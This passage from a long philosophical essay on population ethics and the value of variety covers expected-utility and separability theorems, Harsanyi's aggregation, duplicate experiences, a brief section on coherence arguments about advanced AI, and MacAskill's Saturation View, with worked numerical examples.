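where $L$ gives outcome $o_i$ with probability $p_i$ and $M$ gives it with probability $q_i$. The proof constructs $u$ from the agent's choices when the number of outcomes is finite. The best outcome gets 1, the worst gets 0, and any other outcome gets the probability of the best at which the agent would just as soon take the gamble. Utility in this sense records how an agent ranks gambles, and the agent need not consciously want it.

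The theorem assumes nothing about what the outcomes are. An outcome can be a whole world, so its utility can depend on how the parts of that world differ from one another. Suppose an agent can choose up to 100 objects from 100 types, with repeats allowed, and its utility is the number of distinct types present. A hundred copies of one type score 1, while one object of each type scores 100, the unique maximum.

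This agent is coherent. Every lottery has an expected count of types, so the agent can compare any two lotteries, and its rankings are transitive. It values a world with 30 types exactly as much as an even gamble between worlds with 10 and 50. Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion scales both expected counts equally and adds the same amount to each, so their order stays the same. The agent's preferences can still be unwise, because it ignores how much each type is worth. If only A, B and C are available, it is indifferent between the allocation (98, 1, 1) and equal thirds, since both include all three types.

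### Linear in probabilities, not in resources

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. Raising the chance of an outcome from 0 to 10 percent, by lowering the chance of a fixed alternative, adds as much expected utility as raising it from 80 to 90 percent. This does not imply that the tenth unit of a resource adds as much utility as the ninetieth.

The proof that put all the stock into type A has a counterpart for lotteries. A lottery's expected utility is a weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so it cannot exceed the utility of the best one, and a coherent agent never needs to randomize. But the outcome it picks can itself be a mixture of types, since a corner of the space of lotteries can be an interior point of the space of allocations.

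The agent that adds the square roots of the amounts is an example. It prefers an even mixture of two types, which scores 14.14, to a coin toss between two uniform worlds. Tossing a separate coin for each of the 100 units would produce a mixed world, but the expected score, about 14.12, is slightly lower than for choosing exactly fifty of each.

### The premises that bring uniformity back

To recover the uniform result we have to split the world into pieces and give each piece its own independent value. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, showed when this is possible. Suppose several factors describe each option, at least three of them matter, and preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. Suppose also that the ranking of options which differ in some factors never depends on the fixed levels of the others. Then, on suitably connected spaces of options,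 a sum represents the preferences:

$$V = v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + \dots + v_n(x_n).$$

Three factors are necessary because with two the condition is too weak. Any objective that rises with both amounts would meet it.

If the factors are the amounts of each type, the theorem gives a separate function for each type, and these functions can be curved. For example, the sum of the square roots of the amounts is maximized by a mixture. Separability across types is therefore compatible with variety. However, it rules out objectives that take into account B's resemblance to A, because under them the value of more A relative to more C would depend on how much B there is.

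Now let the factors be ten regions with 10 units each. The value of the world is then the sum of the regional values, so the best contents of one region never depend on the contents of another. The regions might still differ if each had its own value function, with A worth most in one region and C in another. If the same function applies everywhere, the same plan is best for every region (apart from ties), and the regions end up identical, like the groups of 100 units earlier. Under the square-root function each region holds equal thirds, and with constant returns each produces only A.

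The separable pieces can also be moments in time. The abstract of *Population, separability, and discounting*, a Global Priorities Institute seminar at Oxford, gives a reason to doubt separability across times that is unrelated to variety. Economists who discount later wellbeing treat all wellbeing as dated, which implies this separability and makes it hard to account properly for the value of extending a life.

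### Harsanyi's sum and its extension to new people

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed, from assumptions about preferences under risk, that an impartial observer's utility is a weighted sum of individual people's utilities, plus a constant. He assumed that the set of people is fixed, and that each person's preferences and the observer's satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. He also assumed that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is.

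The link makes the observer's utility a function $W$ of the list of individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between outcomes X and Y, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for X and Y, and the observer's is halfway between $W$ at X and $W$ at Y. So $W$ at the midpoint of the two lists must equal the midpoint of its two values, and the same holds for every other probability. $W$ therefore has no curvature and must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

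Harsanyi's theorem conflicts with valuing variety in a simple case. Two people will each have either a life of type A, worth 10, or one of type C, worth 6, and each cares only about their own life. In a matched lottery, a coin gives both people A or both people C. In an opposed lottery, the coin decides who gets A, and the other gets C. Each person has an even chance of 10 or 6 in both lotteries, so both are indifferent, and Harsanyi's observer must be indifferent too. An observer who values variety prefers the opposed lottery because it always produces two kinds of life. That observer can satisfy all four conditions for coherence and still reject the link between individuals' preferences and the observer's.

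Harsanyi's theorem doesn't by itself imply uniform outcomes. If one person thrives on A and another on C, the sum of their utilities is largest when each gets what suits them. Uniformity becomes a risk when a planner can also choose who exists, but the theorem assumes a fixed population.

Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson dealt with populations of different sizes. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, summarize the result: full separability between individuals, together with anonymity, completeness, Pareto and continuity, leaves only one family of theories. Their value functions have the form

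$$V = \sum_i \big[g(w_i) - g(c)\big],$$

where $w_i$ is a person's lifetime welfare, $c$ is the critical level at which an extra life adds nothing, and $g$ is an increasing function. If $g$ is linear, the result is the total view or a critical-level view. If it is concave, benefits to the worse off count for more. In every case a life adds the same amount whoever else exists, so a planner with a budget repeats the life with the largest contribution per unit of resource.

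The proof in the previous section relied on Anonymity, but separability can lead to a monoculture without it. Suppose a theory values the character of a life as well as its welfare, so that a musical life is better than an equally happy unmusical one. If the value of the world is still a sum, and each copy of a life adds the same amount, the best plan is to repeat the best musical life.

### The Egyptology argument and the reply to it

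The usual argument for separability across people is an objection to the average view. Suppose a child would have a welfare of 6. On the average view, the birth improves the world if everyone else who ever lives averages 5, and makes it worse if they average 7. Prospective parents would therefore have reason to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984.

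Under an objective that values variety, too, whether another life of type C is worth more than another of type A can depend on how many C lives there were in ancient Egypt and how many there are on planets nobody will ever visit.

Forethought accepts this, since anybody who prefers Variety to Homogeneity has already denied separability. The argument is therefore not neutral evidence against valuing variety, because its main premise already excludes that value. This reply shows that the position is consistent, but it doesn't remove the intuition that the lives of ancient Egyptians are irrelevant to what we should do now.

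Tarsney and colleagues deny that all violations of separability are equally embarrassing. Somebody might think inequality bad only between people who trade with each other or share a political community. On that view it matters how well off a baby's neighbours will be, which is not absurd in the way that consulting Egyptologists is. Tarsney and colleagues criticize Kalle Grill's proposal to average welfare within each birth cohort and then add up the averages. They argue that an ancient Mesoamerican had no more reason than we do to consider the Egyptians, even those born in the same year as her child, because being born at the same time isn't the right kind of connection.

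For variety, the connection would be resemblance, and Forethought gives a case in which resemblance seems to matter. If perfect replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, it would seem natural to count this against making one more and in favour of creating something new. The intuition is much weaker about whether to have one child, and Forethought designs its own theory so that small populations rarely affect each other's value.

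Grouping lives that resemble each other and adding up the groups may not restore the sum, because resemblance isn't transitive. A chain of small differences can connect two lives that have almost nothing in common, so resemblance doesn't divide a population into separate groups. Tarsney and colleagues point out that morally significant relations are generally not transitive, which is an obstacle for views that sum over groups.

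### When a large background makes the sum return

Someone who rejects separability in principle may still have to act much as if it were true. Tarsney and Thomas (2022) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many non-additive theories come to agree with an additive one as the background population grows. The background population is the minimum number of lives at each welfare level that will exist whatever the agent does.

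The average view shows how. Let the background $Z$ have average welfare $c$, and let an option add a population $X$. Then

$$\text{average}(X+Z) - c \ =\ \frac{\text{total}(X) - c\,|X|}{|X| + |Z|}.$$

The numerator is the value of $X$ on the critical-level view with critical level $c$. When $Z$ is very large, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the numerator determines the ranking.

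In the earlier choice between 6,000 lives of type A and 100 lives of type D, the average view prefers the D lives if there is no background. If there is a background with average welfare 0, the preference flips once the background exceeds 29,400 lives, because the A lives have more total welfare (60,000 against 50,000). If the background averages 5, the critical-level view favours D, and the average view still does too. The background affects which life the planner copies, but the best plan still uses only one type.

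How large the background population must be for the theories to agree depends on the options being compared. When the additive theory ranks one option strictly higher, the other theory does too once the background is large enough, but when the additive theory ranks two options equally, the other theory may still prefer one. For the average view and for "variable value" views, which shift from something like the total view towards the average view as populations grow, agreement also requires the background's average welfare to stay fixed. No single threshold works for all variable value views, because for any population size, some of them stay close to the total view up to that size.

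Theories that penalize inequality converge to additive theories, which generally give priority to the worse off, when the whole distribution of background welfare stays fixed and the measure of inequality is smooth. Geometric rank-discounting, in which each person's weight is a constant fraction of the weight of the next worse-off person, instead converges to a separable but non-additive theory that gives infinite priority to the worse off. Tarsney and Thomas find this theory hard to believe because it implies that, if enough slightly better lives already exist, adding one excellent life can do more harm than any number of even better lives can make up for.

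Roughly 100 billion humans have ever lived, and Tarsney and Thomas count at least as many wild mammals alive today and at least 10 trillion fish. They are confident that the real background population exceeds the present human population by orders of magnitude. For the best possible future, the relevant comparison is with everything a spacefaring civilisation could create. They are much less sure that the background is larger than that, since it would require abundant life beyond our reach.

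All these theories depend only on welfare levels, but the mechanism also operates on objectives that value variety. Suppose the world already holds 10,000 units of A, 10,000 of B and 2,500 of C, and an agent with 100 more units wants to maximize the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. The best plan is to put everything into C, which adds 0.99, while equal thirds add 0.67. The agent's contribution is too small to change how scarce each type is, so its objective is nearly linear, with the highest weight on the scarcest type. The agent therefore fills its own plot with a single type, which makes the world as a whole slightly more varied.

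This fails when types are missing altogether, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero, so an even split between two missing types again beats putting everything into one. This also fails when the agent controls most of the world's resources, as the planner of an entire future would.

### The dispute over coherence theorems and AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI risk have used coherence arguments to predict how advanced AI will behave. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it started with, minus three fees. *There are no coherence theorems* reconstructs the argument as follows: theorems show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a strategy dominated by another available one; advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies, so they will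 be expected-utility maximizers.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) denies that any theorem of this kind exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects four conditions on preferences to an expected-utility representation, but it does not address what happens to an agent that violates one of them. Critics replied that the theorems are real and do describe a kind of coherence. Thornley answers that the argument's premise is false even if we call them coherence theorems.

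The weak point of the coherence argument is its assumption that preferences are complete. Consider an agent that prefers A to a slightly damaged A and has no preference between C and either of them. It might trade A for C, then C for the damaged A, and end up worse off. It can avoid this, while keeping its preferences incomplete, by refusing any option that it ranks below one it has already given up. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought that bringing time and trade into the model makes such an agent look more like an expected-utility maximizer again. This view has some merit, since an agent that refuses the damaged A after trading A for C acts as if it preferred C to the damaged A.

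Philosophers also disagree about whether rationality requires Completeness. Many hold that rationality governs only the judgements an agent actually makes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, while most decision theorists require only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other requirements. Someone who cannot rank a happier uniform world against a less happy varied one has such a gap, and could fill it by preferring either world.

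Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that expected-utility maximization is too easy to satisfy. In his example, reported by Grace (2021), a creature twitching on the ground maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation, so being able to describe its behaviour this way doesn't show that it pursues any goal. Grace still argues that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly argues that the arguments don't show that advanced AI must be coherent, but suggest some pressure towards coherence for a system that already has a minimal degree of goal-directedness.

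Even if that pressure were irresistible, it would not push an agent towards uniformity. Suppose the agent that adds square roots holds 100 units of A, and a trader offers to swap units of A and C for tiny fees. The agent swaps some A for C, though it would have swapped C for A had it started with 100 units of C. The trader cannot use this reversal to keep collecting fees, because the agent ranks whole holdings and that ranking has no cycles. The agent stops trading at or just short of fifty units of each.

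## Diminishing returns within each type, and what counts as a type

An agent that adds the square roots of its holdings stops trading at fifty units of A and fifty of C, because one more unit of either would then add the same amount. Whenever an objective sums a concave function for each type, the best allocation is the one that meets this condition. Such objectives are the simplest that reward variety, but someone has to supply the list of types.

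### The equal-marginal-value rule

Let $f_i(x_i)$ be the value of putting $x_i$ units into type $i$. Its slope, $f_i'(x_i)$, is the type's marginal value, the rate at which value rises as the type gets more. If A and C are both in use and A has the higher marginal value, moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ from C to A raises the total by about $(f_A' - f_C')\,\varepsilon$, so the allocation was not the best one. At the optimum, all the types in use therefore share one marginal value, $\lambda$, and no unused type has a higher one:

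$$f_i'(x_i) = \lambda \ \text{ if } x_i > 0, \qquad f_i'(0) \le \lambda \ \text{ if } x_i = 0.$$

Concavity guarantees that an allocation $x$ that meets this condition is the best. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so for any other allocation $y$ of the same budget,

$$\sum_i f_i(y_i) - \sum_i f_i(x_i) \ \le\ \sum_i f_i'(x_i)(y_i - x_i) \ \le\ \lambda \sum_i (y_i - x_i) = 0.$$

The plain sum of worth is the extreme case. Its marginal values stay at 10, 9 and 6 whatever the amounts, so no two are ever equal, and only A is used.

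Now let the value of each type be its worth times the natural logarithm of its amount. The marginal values are $10/x_A$, $9/x_B$ and $6/x_C$, which are equal when the amounts are proportional to the worths. The worths add up to 25, so the best allocation is (40, 36, 24), where every marginal value is 0.25. With the square root instead of the logarithm, the marginal value of A is $5/\sqrt{x_A}$, and the amounts are proportional to the squares of the worths, 100, 81 and 36. That gives about (46, 37, 17). The logarithm flattens faster, so it spreads the stock more evenly and gives a lower plain total, 868, compared with 896 for the square root and 1,000 for all A. Both functions belong to the constant-elasticity family that economists use to model a taste for variety.

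### Why some types get nothing

The logarithm and the square root are infinitely steep at zero, so every type on the list with any worth gets something. This can take many units away from the more valuable types. Suppose we add a thousand new types worth 0.1 per unit each. Under the logarithmic rule they together take 80 of the 100 units, because their worths add up to 100 and those of A, B and C add up to only 25. Under the square-root rule they take about 4.

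A type can stay at zero only if its first unit has a finite marginal value. Take the function $100\,a_i \log(1 + x_i/100)$, where $a_i$ is the worth per unit. The first unit of a type adds almost exactly $a_i$, and the marginal value halves by 100 units. With a budget of 100, the best allocation is about 58 units of A, 42 of B and none of C. C gets nothing because its first unit would add only about 6, while the marginal value of both A and B is 6.33.

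As the budget grows, more types come into use. Below about 11 units, everything goes to A. Above that, B also receives a share, and C does too once the budget passes about 117. A budget of 1,000 is split into 420 for A, 368 for B and 212 for C. The variety such an objective produces therefore depends on the size of the budget relative to the scale on which returns diminish.

### Relabelling

Suppose A comes in two versions that differ only in the shade of a background object, and someone lists them as separate types, A1 and A2, each worth 10 per unit. The logarithmic rule now divides the stock in proportion to 10, 10, 9 and 6, so each version gets 28.6 units. A's total rises from 40 units to 57, while C falls from 24 to 17. Under the square-root rule, A's total rises from 46 to 63. With ten versions, the logarithmic rule gives A 87 units, and with a hundred it gives 98.5, which is nearly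 a monoculture again.

Merging types has the opposite effect. If we count A and B as a single type, a planner makes only the better of the two, and the logarithmic rule allocates 62.5 units to it and 37.5 to C. So C gets 17, 24 or 37.5 units depending on how we list the types, although nothing about A, B or C has changed.

The plain sum of worth doesn't have this problem, since 40 units of A are worth 400 whatever we call them. A function is unaffected by relabelling only if $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$ for all amounts, and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are linear. Diminishing returns require a curved function, so anyone who wants them within types must say what a type is, and the ethical conclusions depend heavily on that answer.

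### Exact duplicates only

Under the strictest definition of a type, two things belong to the same type only if they are exactly alike. This definition doesn't require us to judge which differences matter, and one view about consciousness seems to explain why duplicates should count for less.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains in identical physical states. Duplication is the thesis that there are two streams of experience, which nobody could tell apart from the inside. Unification is the thesis that there is only one. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, but if Duplication is true, it adds a great deal.

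Bostrom rejects Unification, mainly because of what it implies about harm. It is hard to believe that torturing somebody is less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists somewhere. If the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely, then whatever we do, chance processes will produce every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause pain or pleasure, because every experience exists anyway.

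He also argues that Unification would undermine learning from evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers correctly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 K, and a few mistakenly measure 3.1 K. Our own reading of 2.7 K is evidence for that temperature because correct readings are far more common. If each possible experience existed only once, correct readings would be no more common than mistaken ones. It would also be odd if your brain stopped producing experience at 10:34 tonight because a distant brain had already gone through the same sequence of states.

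Bostrom could find only one explicit opinion in the literature, Zuboff's, which favoured Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table and a procedure that swaps their matter piece by piece until each brain is where the other was. If you are one of them, no single step moves you across the table, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that at every step there are still two streams of experience, whichever brain we say has moved.

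Counting copies isn't entirely simple on Duplication either. Bostrom imagines a computer running a mind, with every wire sliced lengthwise by an insulating sheet. The two halves could then respond separately to different inputs, so there are two minds. If the sheet covers only a large part of the circuitry, part of the stream exists twice. Bostrom concludes that in some such cases the number of identical experiences is a fraction. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* presents a view close to Unification for a similar reason, that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter. But a concave function can take 1.5 copies as input just as it can take 2, so fractions alone don't force anyone to ignore copies.

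Forethought raises a different objection to Unification, about the ideal future. Unification appears in Scott Alexander's story "Answer to Job", in which God explains that two people in perfect bliss are just one person. If Unification is combined with the total view, a planner should create the most efficient experience once, then change the shade of something in the background and create it again, at essentially full value each time. The best future is then a huge number of almost identical lives. In the running example, the planner would make 100 slightly different versions of A. Classified by exact type, that outcome has 6.6 bits of entropy, the most that 100 units can have, but hardly anyone who values variety would want it.

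### Whether a repetition adds value

Diminishing returns do not depend on Unification, since someone can believe that two copies have two experiences and still hold that the second adds less value. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai supposes that you live in one of 100 identical simulations, run by an organisation that has almost no money left. It can keep one simulation and shut down 99, or take a gamble with a 1 percent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 percent chance of losing them all. The expected number of survivors is one in both cases, so the two options are equally good under an additive objective. Dai prefers to keep one for certain and expects most people to agree.

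Unification and diminishing returns both explain this preference. On Unification, extra copies add nothing, so the sure option is worth 1 and the gamble 0.01. If value is the square root of the number of copies, the gamble is worth 0.1 and the sure option still 1. One commenter considers a variation in which somebody else is certain to keep another 50 copies running. The commenter then finds indifference between the two options more reasonable, but would still choose either over switching everything off and spending the money. On Unification, switching everything off would lose nothing. With the square root, keeping one copy adds 0.070 and the gamble adds 0.052, so the gap is much smaller than before and both options are better than switching everything off. The commenter's ranking therefore counts against Unification, though it also fits plain addition.

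Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, asks what repetition is worth at the scale of the whole cosmos. He thinks an infinite universe is the most natural extension of current physics, and that it would contain infinitely many near-duplicates of you and everyone you know. He imagines a cosmos that runs from a Big Bang to a Big Crunch once, one that runs through exactly the same events twice, and one that repeats them forever. If one run is worth $x$, two runs might be worth $x$, $2x$, something in between, or less than $x$.

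To argue that repetition adds value, Schwitzgebel imagines a goldfish that remembers only thirty seconds, as goldfish are popularly but falsely believed to do. It swims round a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, has exactly the same experiences on every lap, and greets the same passing fish as a stranger each time. If we stopped it and explained this, it would not conclude that another lap was pointless, and we would harm it by ending its swim. Schwitzgebel infers that a second run of the cosmos adds value too. He allows that the first run may be special, but wonders whether we respect uniqueness only out of a habit of valuing things by what we would pay when they are scarce. He settles on diminishing returns, and adds that endless repetition has infinite value if the value of each further run doesn't shrink towards zero.

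That condition is stricter than necessary. Under the square root, the value of each further run shrinks towards zero even though the total grows without limit. The total stays finite if the function is bounded, like $x/(1+x)$. But a bounded function is open to a version of Bostrom's objection to Unification, because in an infinite universe every type may already be at its ceiling.

The goldfish example is a good argument against the idea that repetition is worthless, but in it the alternative to another lap is no lap. A planner with a fixed budget has to choose between another lap for this goldfish and the first lap of some other creature, and the example doesn't help with that choice.

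The philosopher Ben Bramble defends the opposite view about a single life, that purely repeated pleasures add nothing to it. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that his view implies either that pleasure and pain affect wellbeing in implausibly different ways, or that a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal suffering.

### Similarity thresholds and graded similarity

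Counting near-copies as copies closes the background-shade loophole. The simplest such rule puts two things in the same type if their similarity is above a threshold. In the running example, A and B have similarity 0.9. If the threshold is just above 0.9, there are three types and C gets 24 units under the logarithmic rule. If it is just below 0.9, there are two types and C gets 37.5. A planner could also exploit the threshold by making things just different enough to count as separate types. Because resemblance isn't transitive, a threshold may not sort things into separate types at all.

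Graded similarity avoids the jump. Each type has a crowding score, which is the sum of the amounts of all types multiplied by their similarity to it. In the running example, a unit of B adds 0.9 to the crowding of A and a unit of C adds 0.1. The worth of each unit is then divided by the square root of its type's crowding score. If different types had zero similarity, this would be the square-root rule again. With the example's similarities, the best allocation is about 72 units of A, none of B and 28 of C. B drops from 37 units to none because a unit of B crowds A almost as much as another unit of A would, and is worth less.

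Listing two identical versions of A changes nothing under this rule, because their units crowd each other fully. If the versions have similarity 0.99, splitting units evenly between them raises A's contribution by about a quarter of one percent, compared with 41 percent under the plain square-root rule. Forethought's theory instead lets each experience spread its value over nearby types, and ecologists have built similarity into their diversity indices. All these schemes still require a judgement about which differences matter, but it is made when setting the similarities rather than when listing the types.

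### Categories that somebody values

The remaining option is to make that judgement openly and list the ways in which variety is worth having. For experiences, Forethought suggests the kind of pleasure (joy, awe, contentment and so on), complexity, the senses involved, what the experience represents, and perhaps its duration and whether it rises or falls. It allows that types, and the distances between them, may be purely ethical notions that we choose because they yield a plausible theory. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that such a map of types rests on the moral intuitions of the people who drew it and not on independent facts, which Forethought itself acknowledges. The objection matters most in disputed cases, where someone with different intuitions would draw a different map and reach a different verdict.

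For example, Forethought leaves welfare out of what defines a type. A reader worried that, in a world of equally comfortable people, the theory would give spare resources to one person because the world had no tycoons yet. Since higher welfare alone doesn't make a new type, making someone richer adds variety only if their life also changes in character. Forethought also considers counting all bad experiences as one type, a choice plainly based on the verdict that many kinds of torture are no worse than the same amount of one kind.

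### Which things lose value when repeated

Informal arguments for variety across persons mostly use comparisons. *Population ethics and the value of variety* compares ten identical people with ten different people, all equally happy, and finds the second group more valuable. It is hard to care much more about 100 identical copies of our universe than about one, but 100 equally good and interestingly different universes sound far more appealing. A commenter on Dai's case imagines a group of nine copies of Bob and one Alice, eight of whom must die, and would spare Alice, although an additive objective gives no reason to.

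Another commenter objected that if we could rescue either eleven identical people or ten different ones, the eleven would argue for their own rescue because there are more of them. Someone replied that identical people might value themselves less, and might prefer to save the one person who was different. A third commenter doubted that merely similar people are alike enough for diminishing returns to begin.

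*Population ethics and the value of variety* then discusses what should vary. Eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, is plausibly twice as good as eating it once. It is less clear that watching a great film twice this way is twice as good, and a musician who writes a song, forgets it and writes it again has suffered something horrible. Some things gain from repetition. Married people usually value another decade with their spouse above a decade with somebody new. A commenter points out that if a planner treats everybody's lives as one long life, this preference for constancy carries over too, and could favour a world where everyone practises the same religion.

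Returns may diminish at different rates for different types, and a single type whose returns don't diminish can take most of the budget. Suppose we add ice cream to the logarithmic rule, with a constant value of 0.2 per unit. A, B and C get resources until their marginal values fall to 0.2, at 50, 45 and 30 units. Every unit beyond those 125 goes to ice cream, so with a budget of 1,000 units, ice cream gets 875.

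## The Saturation View of population ethics

A type whose returns never diminish, like the ice cream above, can take most of a large budget. The Saturation View prevents this by capping the value that any region of similar types can contribute. William MacAskill developed it with Christian Tarsney, and Forethought published his draft on 24 April 2026. MacAskill presents it as a candidate for what Parfit called Theory X, a theory for comparing populations that avoids the field's known paradoxes without unacceptable conclusions of its own. An earlier version discounted each experience by its similarity to others, much as the crowding rule does, but MacAskill dropped it because he thought it had serious problems.

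MacAskill expects the draft to contain errors he hasn't noticed. Forethought's summary describes the full paper with Tarsney as "still work in progress", and the two do not appear to have published it by early October 2026.

### The formal theory

MacAskill pictures a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. Each point on the wheel is a type of experience, and each experience sends current to the lamps above its own type and similar ones. More current makes a point brighter, but by less and less, and no point can exceed a maximum brightness. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel.

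Formally, the wheel is a space $T$ of types with a distance $d(t,s)$ between them and a measure $\mu$, which gives the size of each region. A value-bearer is anything that can have a welfare level, such as a life, an experience or a satisfied preference. Each has a type $t$ and a welfare level $u$. A world is a finite list of value-bearers.

A function $f$ converts welfare into intensity, the current in the analogy. By default $f(u) = u$ for positive welfare, while a concave $f$ would give extra weight to the worse off. A kernel then determines how much of this intensity reaches another type $s$:

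$$\sigma_u(t,s) = \kappa\!\left(\frac{d(t,s)}{R(|u|)}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the reach of a value-bearer, which may grow with its welfare. The function $\kappa$ equals 1 at distance zero, never rises with distance, and equals 0 from the edge of the reach outwards. Adding up the contributions of all value-bearers with positive welfare gives the positive intensity at $s$:

$$I^+(s) = \sum_{i:\,u_i>0} f(u_i)\,\sigma_{u_i}(t_i,s)$$

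Negative welfare has its own intensity, $I^-$, with the same formula. The saturation function $\varphi$ turns each intensity into brightness. It is increasing and concave, starts at 0 and approaches 1. Finally, the cap density $C(s)$ gives the value available at $s$ at full brightness, and its total over the whole space must be finite. The value of a world is

$$V = \int_T C(s)\,\big[\varphi(I^+(s)) - \varphi(I^-(s))\big]\,d\mu(s).$$

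MacAskill calls theories of this form the lumination family. The Saturation View is one of them, and it also limits how far value-bearers reach and how much barely positive ones can contribute.

In the running example, let the reach be 1 and $\kappa(r) = 1 - r$, so that the kernel equals the similarities in the table. Each unit of A adds 10 to the intensity at A, 9 at B and 1 at C, while each unit of B adds 8.1, 9 and 0.9. A unit of B never adds more than a unit of A anywhere, so the best plan contains no B. If $\varphi(x) = x/(x+100)$ and each type has a cap of 1, the best plan is about 63 units of A and 37 of C, worth 2.46 out of a possible 3, compared with 2.31 for all A. If we replace the 100 in $\varphi$ with 1,000, the best plan is all A, because the stock is now too small for saturation to matter much.

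### The nine-cell model

MacAskill also gives a toy version with nine types in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer types hold value-bearers with welfare of 0.01 or more, or −0.01 or less, and the central type holds those closer to zero. An outer value-bearer divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones, which makes four cells for a corner type and six for a type in the middle of an edge. A central value-bearer adds brightness only to its own cell. The saturation function is $x/(x+1)$, and the value of a world is the total positive brightness across the cells minus the total negative brightness.

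One of his worlds has two red experiences with welfare 3 and 5, a purple one with 6 and a turquoise one with −4. Red is a corner type, so its total of 8 adds 2 to each of four cells. Purple, the edge type next to it, adds 1 to each of six cells, including red's four. Four cells then have intensity 3 and two have intensity 1, for a brightness of 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Turquoise, another corner type, gives four cells a negative intensity of 1, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2. The world's total value is 4 − 2 = 2.

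A world of one type lights at most six cells, so it stays below 6 however many copies it contains. A world with all eight outer types lights all nine cells and can approach 9:

| Total welfare | All in one edge type | Equal welfare in eight outer types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 72 | 5.54 | 7.90 |
| 720 | 5.95 | 8.87 |

When there is little welfare to distribute, variety hardly matters in the model. Even at large scales, very little variety is needed. The two edge types at the middle of opposite sides together light all nine cells, so enough copies of just these two kinds of experience can also approach 9.

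### Reach and softness

The limited reach condition keeps a monoculture well below the best possible world. It requires that no value-bearer lights anything beyond a fixed maximum distance, and that the region within that distance of any type leaves out at least some fixed amount of the total cap. The running example violates this condition because C lies within A's reach, so enough copies of A would light all three types and approach 3. With a reach of 0.5, A would never light C, and a world of A alone would stay below 2.

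MacAskill's default assumption, tiny reach, is stronger. Each value-bearer lights at most a very small fraction $\tau$ of the total cap, so lighting everything takes at least $1/\tau$ value-bearers spread across very different types. He thinks that coming close to the best possible world might take trillions of trillions of forms of life or experience. Tiny reach also weakens the Egyptology objection, because the values of two populations add up if they light no common region. This cannot happen in the nine-cell model, because every outer cell touches the centre and any two populations overlap there.

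Soft saturation keeps $\varphi$ nearly straight until very many similar experiences exist. MacAskill's example is

$$\varphi(x) = \frac{x}{(1+x^k)^{1/k}}.$$

With $k = 1$ this is the function in the nine-cell model, which at half its maximum gives only half of what a straight line would. With $k = 10$ the shortfall at half the maximum is about one part in 10,000. A larger $k$ is meant to make the view agree with the total view in ordinary cases, as Newtonian mechanics agrees with modern physics at ordinary speeds.

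That agreement also requires spillover to conserve total intensity. In the general formula, spillover adds intensity at neighbouring types without reducing it at the value-bearer's own type, so types with close neighbours count for more. In the running example, a unit of A is worth 10 but adds 20 over the three types, while a unit of C is worth 6 and adds only 7.2. Far from saturation, the formula would therefore undervalue the most distinctive type relative to the others. Forethought notes that the kernel can be rescaled so that spillover conserves the total, but leaves this optional. The nine-cell model conserves the total.

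### The Mere Addition Paradox

In Parfit's paradox, plausible steps lead from an excellent world to a dismal one. Let world A contain 1,000 people with welfare 100. In A+, the same people have welfare 101, and 999,000 extra people have welfare 0.1. Everyone in A is better off in A+ and the extra lives are worth living, so A+ seems at least as good as A. In Z, the same million people all have welfare 0.3. The average rises from 0.2009 to 0.3 and inequality disappears, so Z seems better than A+, and therefore better than A. By adding more extra people, we can make the final welfare as close to zero as we like. This leads to the Repugnant Conclusion that for any excellent population, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living.

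MacAskill answers that both steps ignore variety. He restricts the two principles to cases in which every value-bearer keeps its type. In the nine-cell model, the excellent world contains $10^{49}$ experiences of each outer type at welfare 10 and has a value close to 9. Adding $10^{100}$ experiences at welfare 0.001 improves it slightly. But leveling everyone down to barely positive welfare would then change some of their types, because only the central type has welfare that low. A world with only that type always has a value below 1.

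Low-welfare confinement generalizes this. It requires that the best world of value-bearers with barely positive welfare, however many there are, be worth strictly less than the best world of value-bearers above that level.

MacAskill claims that the nine-cell model satisfies both restricted principles, but it violates the second in a small case. Suppose there is one red experience at welfare 4 and 1,000 experiences of the opposite corner type at welfare 2, and then the red one falls to 3 while the others rise to 2.1. No experience changes type, average welfare rises from 2.002 to 2.101, and the gap between best and worst off shrinks. Yet the value of the world falls by about 0.21, because the common type is already near its ceiling and the red one is not. The model still blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, but it does not reconcile that result with equality in the way MacAskill claims in the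 draft.

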